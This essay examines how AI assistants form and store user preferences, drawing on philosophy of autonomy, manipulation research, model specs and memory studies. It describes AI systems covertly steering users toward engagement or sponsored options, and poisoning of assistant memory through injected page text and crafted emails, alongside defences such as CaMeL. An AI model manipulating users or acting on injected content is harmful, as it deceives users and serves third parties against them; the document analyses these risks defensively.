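The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several objections. People don't approve of everything that is authentically theirs, so disapproval can't show that a desire isn't their own. Whatever distorted the desire may also have distorted the person's reflection on it. A summer of photographs could lead the woman both to want the resort and to be pleased that she wants it. And if the first judgement has to be confirmed by a second, it seems that the second has to be confirmed by a third, and so on without end.

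On a third view, the preferences that count are those a person would have if she knew the facts. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his *informed preference*, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for medicine A. Harsanyi also excludes *spurious* preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste affected because it is fashionable. He accepts a drug addict's own considered judgement about whether to quit, even if the addict later lacks the willpower to act on it.

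Suppose the photographs showed the woman an empty beach, but the real one is crowded from June to October. If learning this would make her lose interest, her preference is mistaken in Harsanyi's sense. If she knows about the crowds, the prices and the alternatives and still wants to go, the preference counts, whoever gave her the idea. Harsanyi considers only present preferences, so her indifference in May does not count against an informed wish in September.

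Informed preferences are hypothetical, and Harsanyi says that nobody can observe them directly. An assistant that acted on its own estimate of them could overrule its user while claiming to serve her. It is safer for the assistant to tell her about the crowds and see what she decides. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test of whether a desire is rational, in which the person considers the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, and sees whether the desire survives. Those facts can include where the desire came from, so she might have to consider the resort's payments as well as its beach.

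On the fourth view, that origin is the main question. The philosopher Jon Elster took his best-known example from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Such *adaptive preferences* adjust to what is available without the person intending it. Elster contrasted them with tastes people deliberately cultivate, as when someone short of money teaches herself to enjoy cheap holidays. If an assistant stops offering the mountains and the woman gradually stops missing them, her contentment resembles the fox's.

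John Christman turned the idea into a test, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. The test also requires that nothing was suppressing her reflection and that she wasn't deceiving herself. It allows influence she would have been happy to receive, such as a friend's enthusiasm.

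Like Harsanyi's test, this one depends on a hypothetical, and small accidents could change the answer. It can also give odd results, since a pianist may love to play and still hate how a harsh teacher taught her. But an assistant with good provenance records could make the test less hypothetical. It could tell the woman that it had suggested the resort 30 times since June and that the resort paid for 20 of those suggestions, and she could then say whether she minds.

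### What makes influence manipulative

These views need a way to tell objectionable influence from ordinary influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Persuasion offers people reasons to consider and coercion removes their alternatives, but people usually know when either is happening to them.

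Susser and colleagues classify deception as a kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to steer someone covertly. Some nudges, which change how options are presented, are manipulative and others are not. A nutrition label helps people think, while putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulates them because it works through a bias they don't notice. Susser and colleagues allow that the benefit may justify placing the food this way. They still count the manipulation as a harm, because a person whose bad habit vanished overnight for no reason she could find would be better off but would no longer understand herself.

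*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, disputes this link. It argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. If so, showing that the resort manipulated the woman would not prove that the September wish isn't hers.

It is also hard to say what "intentionally" means when training produced the behaviour and nobody planned it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore describe manipulation by AI through four features, each of which has problems:

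| Feature | Meaning for an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | A system may not act on an incentive, and may manipulate by chance without one |
| Intent | The system's behaviour fits reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective | Researchers disagree on how to measure it, but without it accidents count as manipulation |
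| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear what they must know: that a system is at work, how it decides or how its developers trained it |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Someone has to judge which changes are bad, and compared with what |

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely a requirement for manipulation. If people know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it, they are being persuaded. Someone can even ask to be influenced, for example by telling a recommender to get her interested in mathematics. Persuasion also doesn't have to be purely rational. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body contain no new information for most smokers, but they aren't clearly manipulative.

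*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. A lonely user may know that her assistant earns a commission and still find its recommendations hard to refuse. Conversely, people rarely notice how a clear layout helps them choose, and few would object to that help.

### Five cases

The woman could have come to want the resort in several ways. A documentary about the Californian coast may have moved her to tears. The film-maker intended this, but she knew the film had a point of view and can disagree with it afterwards. Under all four views, the assistant would normally honour her wish. A friend's tip is equally straightforward unless the friend secretly earns a referral fee. The friend's description may then still be accurate, but the woman lacks a fact she would use to weigh it.

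*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them. A clear "sponsored" label reveals the objective, but not why a sponsored picture appeared on the evening after the user had a bad day at work. Susser and colleagues would still object if the system had chosen that moment to exploit the user's mood. They object in the same way to a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people with suspected depression at the hours when they feel worst, although an ordinary advertisement with the doctor's contact details would be harmless.

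Now suppose the resort appears a hundred times over the summer in places she hardly notices, such as the sample hotel in a packing list, the background of a picture and the example in an answer about tipping. Each mention has little effect, and she couldn't easily work out their combined effect. If the resort paid for the mentions to produce that combined effect, this is manipulation on Susser and colleagues' definition. If nobody paid, and the assistant learned in training that beach pictures keep her talking, there is still an incentive and the influence is still covert, but the intent is uncertain. Her situation in September is the same either way, so a rule for honouring preferences shouldn't depend on proving what the system intended.

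Holders of the first view would honour the resulting wish. On the informed view, she should first hear any facts that could change her mind. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted had she noticed the mentions, and many people would have. The mentions influenced her over the summer without her noticing. Telling her now can't change that, but it lets her take their influence into account before she books.

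The last case begins with a planted memory. In May, the resort's newsletter caused the assistant to record that she loved cliffside suites, which was false. The assistant acted on the entry all summer, and by September she did love them. The assistant should still delete the old entry, because its date and evidence are wrong. If she says she wants to go, it should record the new statement with September's date. It should also re-examine other conclusions that relied on the false entry.

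Assistants should also be careful for reasons beyond the woman's own welfare. If they give full weight to any planted preference that its victim eventually comes to share, companies can plant preferences to acquire customers. An assistant can book her room without counting the summer's suggestions as evidence for sending her more of the same, so the resort would gain one booking but not a permanent place in her user model.

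### Which version of the user to serve

The woman's view of the resort changed between May and September, so an assistant designed to satisfy her preferences has to decide which ones to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* opens with a similar conflict. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later she tells it to order fast food anyway. An assistant that had learned to maximize her eventual satisfaction might also have found that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content in a way that her earlier self would find horrifying.

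The paper represents each version of a person with a *reward function*, a rule that scores what the AI system does. For example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. Over three steps, showing him one at each step gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while showing him none gives 0. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he didn't want this at the start.

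The example has no answer that both versions of Bob accept, and the paper calls such situations normatively ambiguous. It compares eight rules for resolving them:

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves the person satisfied |
| The person at the start | The system resists later changes of mind |
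| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop further |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The person at the next step only | One-step influence such as clickbait still pays |
| One version chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

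Judging by the preferences a person starts with can preserve earlier influence, though it sounds safest because the system apparently gains nothing by changing her. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, this rule keeps him one, and pulls him back if he later recovers. The rule can also push people away from where they began. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system serving his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy throughout.

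The last rule in the table, the paper's own proposal, permits influence that every version of the person would accept, such as good teaching. The invented figures for the woman's tastes before and after seven coastal suggestions show its weakness. By her original tastes, a mountain trip scores 0.95 and a coastal trip 0.30. By her new tastes, the coastal trip scores 0.75 and the mountain trip 0.66. Whichever trip she would book without advice, the assistant can't steer her to the other, because the switch would leave her worse off by one of the two sets of tastes. The assistant may therefore have to say nothing, even when she has asked for ideas.

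The results assume that the system knows the preferences of every version of the user perfectly, so better inference wouldn't remove the conflict. But they don't show that every assistant must fail. People don't need a general theory of whose judgement counts to help friends whose tastes change, and the paper offers this as a reason to hope that assistants can find acceptable compromises too.

One possible compromise is to ask people how they want to change. The paper's model cannot directly represent such *meta-preferences*, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. They also propose asking people after a change whether they approve of it. A travel assistant could ask whether the woman wants new kinds of holiday or more of what she already likes. She may not know, and a company may not want to act on an answer that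 costs it money. People can also withdraw a meta-preference, as Alice did with her request to refuse fast food.

### Serving more than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the argument's first premise as a complete account of what an assistant should do. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. A preference for the coast, for example, might come from valuing quiet or time with family, and the assistant could serve those values elsewhere. Some options may also be incomparable, in which case there is no correct ranking to discover.

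Honouring informed preferences is a partial solution, because people often change their minds by learning something. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort or a new way of life, and their later preferences needn't be better informed than their earlier ones. Someone who takes up an art in order to appreciate it hasn't corrected a mistake, and neither has someone who adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment, although most people would welcome the first change and regret the second.

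They propose designing assistants around the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. A good assistant wouldn't assume that what someone wants in one setting carries over to another. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and it would let a person's values develop without manipulating them. The woman's assistant failed by this standard in the summer, even if she is satisfied in September. A human assistant who took a fee to keep leaving one resort's brochures on her desk would have failed in the same way.

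Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that existing training already separates these standards from preferences. Raters who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. This counts against keeping preferences as the target on the grounds that the standards matter only because people prefer assistants that follow them. An assistant must still learn what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, because a rule against assuming too much doesn't determine whether it should suggest the coast.

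A harder objection is that the ideal of a good assistant raises the original question again, because it permits people's values to change in acceptable ways and somebody still has to say which ways are acceptable. Appealing to the assistant's role does help in one respect, since people can agree that an assistant shouldn't secretly take the resort's money without first agreeing on what makes a preference authentic.

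### Agreement in practice

All of these positions support the rule that an assistant should never store a preference as the user's own if she has never endorsed it. If she doesn't hold the preference, there is no present want to respect, nothing for her to approve on reflection and no history of her acquiring it. The assistant may still keep a guess if it labels the guess as a guess.

People who hold these positions also mostly agree about direct requests. Someone who doubts that the September wish is fully the woman's own can still think the assistant should book the room, perhaps after mentioning the crowds and the payments. Exceptions such as Alice's arise when the user has asked the assistant in advance to refuse.

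They disagree about what the assistant may do with an induced preference after she confirms it. Holders of the first view would let it shape future suggestions like any other taste. The others would first want her to have reflected on it, learned the relevant facts or found out how it arose. One honest conversation could meet all three requirements, but most people wouldn't want one about every restaurant, so it makes sense to reserve it for expensive or lasting choices and for preferences that someone paid to create.

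Suppose they have that conversation, and she says she knows about the resort's payments and still wants to go. A summer of photographs may also have shaped this answer, but the assistant can't consult a version of her who never saw them, and refusing to book would replace her judgement with its own. It can book the room and also suggest the mountains the next time she asks for ideas.

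## Rules for recording, confirming and showing preferences

If an assistant shouldn't record a preference as the user's own until she has endorsed it, its designers need rules for what it may record, how long it may keep it and when it must ask. The errors and attacks described so far suggest five. The assistant may use outside content to answer a question, but not to record a preference. It keeps the source and speaker attached to a claim through every summary. It applies an entry only in the context the entry came from. It lets weakly supported entries expire. It asks the user before an entry affects a high-stakes decision.

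Adding the rules one at a time changes what the assistant stores after the woman's evening of reading about the resort:

| Rule added | What the memory holds |
|---|---|
| None | Wants to visit the resort |
| Outside content can't write a preference | Read four pages about the resort |
| Source and speaker stay attached | Read four pages about the resort on 3 May, written by the resort, two travel bloggers and the chamber of commerce. She didn't say why. |
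| Entry limited to its context | The same, for use only if she returns to this research |
| Weak entries expire | The same, until 17 May |

When she asks for weekend ideas on 24 May, the assistant has nothing about the resort in memory. If it still had the entry, it would have to check with her before paying for a room.

### Reading a page without recording a preference

The assistant has to read the resort's page to tell the woman what the resort costs, and the rule on outside content allows this. The rule only stops the assistant from inferring her tastes from the page. It would have kept out the Atlas entry about someone "interested in and planning" a trip to Big Sur, and the newsletter thanking her for being a fan of cliffside suites.

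A strict version of this rule would discard a lot of good evidence. Hotels write booking confirmations and shops write receipts, so the assistant could learn nothing from ten years of mountain holiday bookings in the user's inbox. The source filter that Hossain and colleagues tested rejected many genuine changes of mind for this reason. A looser version lets outside content support a guess, which the assistant labels as a guess until the user confirms it by word or action.

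Neither version can handle outside text that arrives in the user's own message, as it did with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. Such text can also cause errors when there is no attacker. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws inferences about people from their exported ChatGPT conversations, and 18 regular users rated 215 of the inferences about themselves. One had pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the tool treated a detail of the role as a fact about the applicant.

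### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) has nearly the same rule, which is that Claude should treat instructions in such material "as information rather than as commands".

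OpenAI's exceptions are more explicit. A user can delegate authority to a document, sometimes without saying so. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature may expect it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* restrict this implied authority to cases where following the document matches the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should consider the fact that they are there when it decides what to do for the user.

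| Question | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give instructions? | OpenAI, developers and users, plus sources to which they delegate authority | Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users |
| What if the user's wishes are unclear? | Assume the goals of an average, reasonable person, state assumptions, and ask before costly steps | Look for the most plausible reading, and ask if the request is truly ambiguous |
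| What if the user makes a questionable choice? | Push back politely, then respect the decision | Voice concerns, then respect decisions about the user's own life |
| What about commercial goals? | Never pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself | Don't encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest |

These rules wouldn't have prevented the assistant's mistake in May. It did treat the resort's brochure as information, but it treated information about the resort as information about the woman. OpenAI also tells its models to consider third parties' plausible goals when interpreting a request. That makes sense for the sister, whose wedding the woman is helping to plan, but the resort's goals shouldn't count as a reason to recommend it.

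A memory entry could have limited authority, as one of OpenAI's examples suggests. A shop's developer gives the model a customer's communication preferences in quotation marks and says to use them for style only. The quoted text includes instructions to end each answer with a thank-you line and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the line but refuse a request for free shipping. Similarly, a stored preference could affect how an assistant ranks its suggestions without authorizing the assistant to spend money.

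OpenAI addressed memory more directly in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. An entry based on one evening's reading is one such case, because the guess is reasonable but may still be wrong.

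Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, addresses the same problem by warning against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. It accepts a user's reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection, which resembles Frankfurt's test for desires. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. An assistant that learned to show the woman beach pictures all summer because they kept her talking would fail that standard, even if she now wants to go.

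The constitution also covers operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude. If the resort built a booking assistant on Claude, it could restrict Claude to discussing the resort, but it could not have Claude invent a last-minute rush for rooms, because Anthropic doesn't let operators turn Claude against its users by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions.

Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude.

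### Enforcing the separation in software

A model can fail to follow a written rule, so some security researchers enforce the separation with ordinary software. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. One model receives the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the outside content and extracts the values the program needs, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks a security policy before each action.

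Suppose the woman writes, "Email my sister the resort's price for June." The program fetches the page, has the second model extract the price, finds the sister's address in the contacts and sends the message. A hidden line on the page can't add another recipient, because the model that wrote the program never read the page. The line could still cause the second model to extract the wrong price. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

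An assistant's memory could use the same method. The policy would treat saving a preference as an action and allow it only if the preference came from words the user typed. The emails that MEMGHOST wrote would fail this check however natural they sounded.

But CaMeL barely addresses content that only sways a conclusion. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the text a user reads, such as one that makes an assistant summarize an email wrongly. If the assistant ranks the resort first after reading a page that praises the cliffs, it hasn't taken any action that a policy could block.

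Tracking also works poorly when evidence is mixed. The conclusion that the woman likes the coast might rest on her clicks, the text of the pages and her own remark about loving the sea. A strict policy would reject the conclusion because some of the evidence came from outside, even if her remark was enough to support it, while a lenient policy would accept it even if nearly all the support came from the resort's text. The assistant needs a measure of how much the conclusion depends on outside text, but the label shows only that such text contributed. Drawing the inference again without the resort's pages would give a rough answer, but it requires running the model twice.

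### Keeping sources attached

If the woman later mentions her sister's wedding, an assistant that has stored who wrote the four pages and when she read them can work out why she read them. If it had stored only a wish to visit, it would have no reason to reconsider that wish.

This rule causes an assistant to miss few additional preferences. When Zhan and colleagues told models to preserve the source, the models kept almost as many claims and removed the source from far fewer. The main drawbacks are storage and privacy. Longer entries leave less room for other memories, and a full record of who said what would keep the sister's wedding plans in the assistant's memory of the woman, where the sister can't see or delete them. An assistant could reduce the privacy problem by storing "a relative's event" instead of the details.

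Seo and colleagues found that a model may not discount a stranger's opinion even when it is correctly labeled, and Zhan and colleagues found the same for the assistant's own suggestions.

### Limiting entries to their context

People share a lot of material with an assistant to get a task done, without meaning to describe themselves. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool recorded an interest in acting. For others, it recorded class assignments as lasting research interests. Twelve of the 18 participants objected to some inferences because those inferences came from outside what they saw as their main use of ChatGPT. One, who used it mostly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

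ChatGPT's project-only memory is one version of a context limit. Chats in a project can draw on one another but not on chats outside it, and outside chats can't draw on the project. If the woman had planned the wedding in such a project, those chats could not have affected her weekend suggestions.

Limiting each preference to the task in which the user stated it also keeps useful preferences from carrying over to other tasks. A vegetarian who mentions her diet while planning a wedding menu would have to mention it again when she asks for a restaurant recommendation. The assistant could ask whether a preference applies more widely, but it would then interrupt her more often.

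Context limits also fail when two purposes share a subject. The woman's research for her sister and her own long weekend both concern travel, so an entry limited to "travel" would still produce the wrong suggestion. The entry has to be limited to the purpose of the research, which she never told the assistant.

### Letting weak entries expire

The 17 May date in the table is based on CAPTURE's 14-day limit for quarantined claims. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted something similar. One complained that the system could treat a single mention as "a large core memory", and another wanted it to forget information that was useful only for a particular task.

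Expiry can also remove real preferences that rarely come up. Someone who skis once a year gives the assistant no reason to remember skiing for the other eleven months. How long the assistant keeps a preference should therefore depend on how strong the evidence for it is. It should remember "I'm allergic to shellfish" even if the user says it only once, but let a preference inferred from a single page visit expire.

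A third party can keep an entry from expiring by repeating itself. If every mention restarts the 14 days, a weekly newsletter from the resort will renew the entry indefinitely. Only the user's own actions should renew it, and the assistant should treat even those with caution, because when she clicks on something it suggested, the suggestion partly caused the click.

A deleted entry may also come back if the original evidence remains. OpenAI says that when someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from chats still in the history. An assistant that rereads old material in the background could likewise restore an expired guess, unless it records that it has already considered and dropped that guess.

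### Asking before a costly decision

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the assistant is about to do. If *p* is the probability that an entry is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of interrupting the user, and she would answer correctly, the assistant should ask when:

p × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance the woman doesn't want to stay at the resort, and that an interruption is as bad for her as losing $2. If the assistant books a $900 room that she can't cancel without checking with her, the expected loss is $90, so it should ask first. If it only adds the resort to a list of ideas, a mistake might waste a dollar's worth of her attention. The expected loss is then 10 cents, which is less than the $2 loss from interrupting her, so asking isn't worthwhile.

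Under a similar rule in OpenAI's Spec, a model given instructions of unclear origin, such as text a user may have pasted without reading, should lean toward asking for confirmation before any action that could have bad consequences. OpenAI also warns that constant requests for approval can train people to approve everything, and Anthropic lists unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the ways Claude can be unhelpful. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant limits interruptions by grouping its questions. Before booking a business trip to London, it sends one message with the dates, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, any of which the user can correct.

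The wording of the question can also affect the answer. "Shall I book the resort you've been wanting to visit?" repeats the false entry, and a distracted user might say yes. "Is this trip for you, or were you looking on someone else's behalf?" gives the woman a reason to mention her sister.

A rule based on cost cannot catch a gradual change in the user's tastes. Seeing a picture of the resort costs the woman nothing, so the assistant could show her pictures of it all summer without asking her anything. By the time it asks about the booking in September, she sincerely wants to go. To catch this earlier, the assistant would have to count its suggestions and tell her when one company's property keeps appearing.

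### What users accept and what they can correct

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were mostly curious about what the tool had inferred. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but they didn't want the system to know everything it inferred correctly. They considered 23 of 166 accurate inferences not useful for it to know. Average comfort was 1.74 for inferences that were both surprising and intrusive, compared with 4.82 for those that were neither.

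Participants were uncomfortable with inferences for different reasons, which called for different controls. They wanted to correct wrong inferences, but sometimes let an accurate but private one stand as long as nobody else could use it. They could make these decisions because the tool linked each inference to the messages behind it. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so the results don't show what ChatGPT itself infers. They also don't show how often its users would object, because the sample was small, young and unusually familiar with AI.

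ChatGPT gives users some of these controls, but the woman might still struggle to remove the false entry about the resort. The list of sources under an answer and the memory summary can both be incomplete. If the list names a chat or email, she may be able to open it and mark it as not relevant. If the entry appears in the summary, "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to it less but doesn't delete the original source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in files and connected apps.

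She also has to notice the mistake before she can correct it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves but find it much harder to see a wrong assumption by the system. It would help if the memory page marked which entries she had stated and which the system had inferred, because she could then check the inferences first.

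Even a visible control may have little effect. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension let them reject a video with one click, which sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group and none for the control group. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

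YouTube may have changed since then, and a recommender differs from an assistant's memory. But the most effective button blocked a source, while the weakest ones let users express an opinion about a single video. An assistant could offer the same choice by letting the woman delete the entry about the resort and stop the assistant from using the resort's emails to learn about her. Designers should then test whether this changes the suggestions she gets, as Mozilla did with YouTube.

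### Keeping advertisers away from memory and answers

Users in the study by Monteiro and colleagues trusted the company running the assistant much more than advertisers. Their average comfort with the company using an inference to improve conversations was 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for advertisers using one to target ads and 2.34 for outside tools using one to act on the user's behalf. Some participants feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other weaknesses, and one wanted OpenAI to always ask before sharing anything with a third party.

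OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 with *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Users could turn off ad personalization. The next month, Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses.

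OpenAI can keep its promise not to show the woman's chats to the resort and still use them to choose which ads she sees. If she then clicks an ad for the resort or asks ChatGPT about it, the ad has influenced her side of the conversation. An assistant that learns from the conversation could record an interest in the resort and use it in later answers, even though the resort never saw the assistant's memory of her or paid for a recommendation. To prevent this, the assistant would need to record that an ad prompted her question and give the question less weight as evidence of what she wants.

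These policies also do not cover payments that never pass through the company running the assistant. The resort can pay travel bloggers for favourable reviews, and an assistant with no advertising may still read them when the woman asks where to spend a long weekend.

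## Measuring whether the user model reflects the user

Rules about what an assistant may record are worth having only if they make the user model more accurate. This accuracy, or *fidelity*, is how well the model matches the user, as opposed to how well it predicts her clicks or pleases whoever grades the answers. Fidelity is hard to check because measuring it directly requires a correct list of everything the user wants, and no such list exists for real people. CAPTURE's benchmark and HorizonBench can mark answers right or wrong because they use simulated users, whose preferences are already listed.

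Evidence from a real person often conflicts. Suppose a woman says in an April survey that she likes quiet inland hotels. In July she books a week at a beach resort with her nieces, and in August she calls it her best holiday in years. A user-model entry that records a preference for inland hotels matches her survey answer but not her booking or her later judgement. Any of the three could mislead. People sometimes report the tastes they would like to have, the nieces had a say in the booking, and good weather may have improved her verdict. A tester therefore needs several measures and has to know what each can miss.

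### Faithfulness to what the user said

The most direct check is to compare each stored entry with what the user typed. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* for 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested and donated copies of their data. Of these users, 65 had at least one entry. The data include a log message for each memory update, so the researchers could trace every entry to the user's message just before it.

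To find out who had started each update, the researchers searched these messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". They found one in only 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without a request. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, because a search like this can miss requests worded differently. The phrases the paper lists are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the search would need to have missed a great many requests to change the conclusion that users ask for few of their memories.

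An unrequested memory can still be correct. The paper's headline figure is that 84% of memories are grounded in what users said, but this is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. The overlap was 63% when the researchers used only the user's messages from the same conversation, and 47% when they used only the message that led to the memory.

Word overlap does not reliably show whose preference an entry describes. If the woman writes "my sister wants a beach wedding" and the assistant stores "User wants a beach wedding", four of the five words in the entry come from her message. The fifth, "user", probably occurs in earlier memories, which the researchers included in the history, so the false entry would probably score 100%.

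Dash and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of them as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 memories and agreed with about 94% of the ratings.

One of the weakly supported entries was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT had stored after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. The entry is probably right, but the person could have been making a playlist for a friend. Some of the low ratings were mistakes. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. The judge called this unsupported because it had seen the messages but not the file.

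The opposite mistake matters more for outside influence. The method doesn't separate what users typed from what they pasted, so it would count a line from the resort's brochure as the user's own statement. Including earlier memories in the history also lets one error support another. If ChatGPT had wrongly stored that the woman wanted to visit the resort, a later entry about her planning a trip there would look well founded.

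The overall ratings may not hold for preferences. GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as describing a mental state, and 73% of those as including a desire (a preference, wish or goal), which is about 38% of all memories. Many of the rest record facts that are easier to get right, such as a name. The study also began with memories that ChatGPT had saved, so it can't show which preferences ChatGPT missed. It covers the older saved memories rather than the system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

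### Predicting what the user does next

Another approach tests whether the user model helps predict the user's behaviour, regardless of how it describes her. *BehaviorMem* does this with logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, covering 1,194 users and 913,271 visits over more than three years. The researchers split each user's history into batches, most with at least 50 visits. After each batch, a memory system updated its profile of the user. A separate language model then used the profile to predict which product categories from a list would interest the user in the next batch.

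Interest meant a purchase, an item saved or put in the basket, or sustained browsing. A shallow click alone didn't count, which removes some of the weakest evidence. Each list contained three wrong categories for every right one, and the model had to pick as many categories as there were right ones. The score is:

Recall = right categories picked ÷ all right categories

Picking at random would give 25%. The researchers ran two versions of the test. The "remember" version used categories that the user had visited before, or new ones in a part of the shop that she knew well. The "infer" version used new categories in parts of the shop that she had barely visited or never visited, so the profile had to support a guess about her broader tastes. With the stronger of the two models that made the picks, the scores were:

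| What the model read before picking | Remember | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| The user's recent history, unsummarized | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| A list of categories ranked by past activity | 65.2% | 44.1% |
| The memory system that the researchers designed | 65.0% | 48.3% |
| Mem0 | 44.4% | 42.1% |

The ranked list did as well as the best memory system on the first test and only about four points worse on the second, even though it contains no claims about what the user likes or why. A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that the claims in a user profile are true.

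Prediction can even reward false claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people in a group of 100 love the coast and book the resort every summer. This year the resort offers half-price weekends to 40 of the others. Thirty of them accept because it is cheap, though they would have been just as happy in the mountains. Two assistants have recorded different people as lovers of the coast and predict that exactly those people will book:

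| Who the assistant records as loving the coast | Bookings predicted correctly | Tastes described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 people who do | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Those 10 and all 40 who received the offer | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The second assistant has learned the effect of the advertising campaign and recorded it as a taste. It predicts this summer's bookings much better, but it is wrong about 40 people's tastes. It could have made the same predictions without false claims by recording who received the offer. A tester who looks only at predictions can't tell these two records apart.

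Repeating the test after the offer ends would help distinguish a passing response to a discount from a lasting preference. If only the original 10 people book next summer, the first assistant will be right about all 100 and the second about 60. But if the other visitors came to like the coast during their cheap weekends, many of them will return, and the second assistant's entries will have become partly true.

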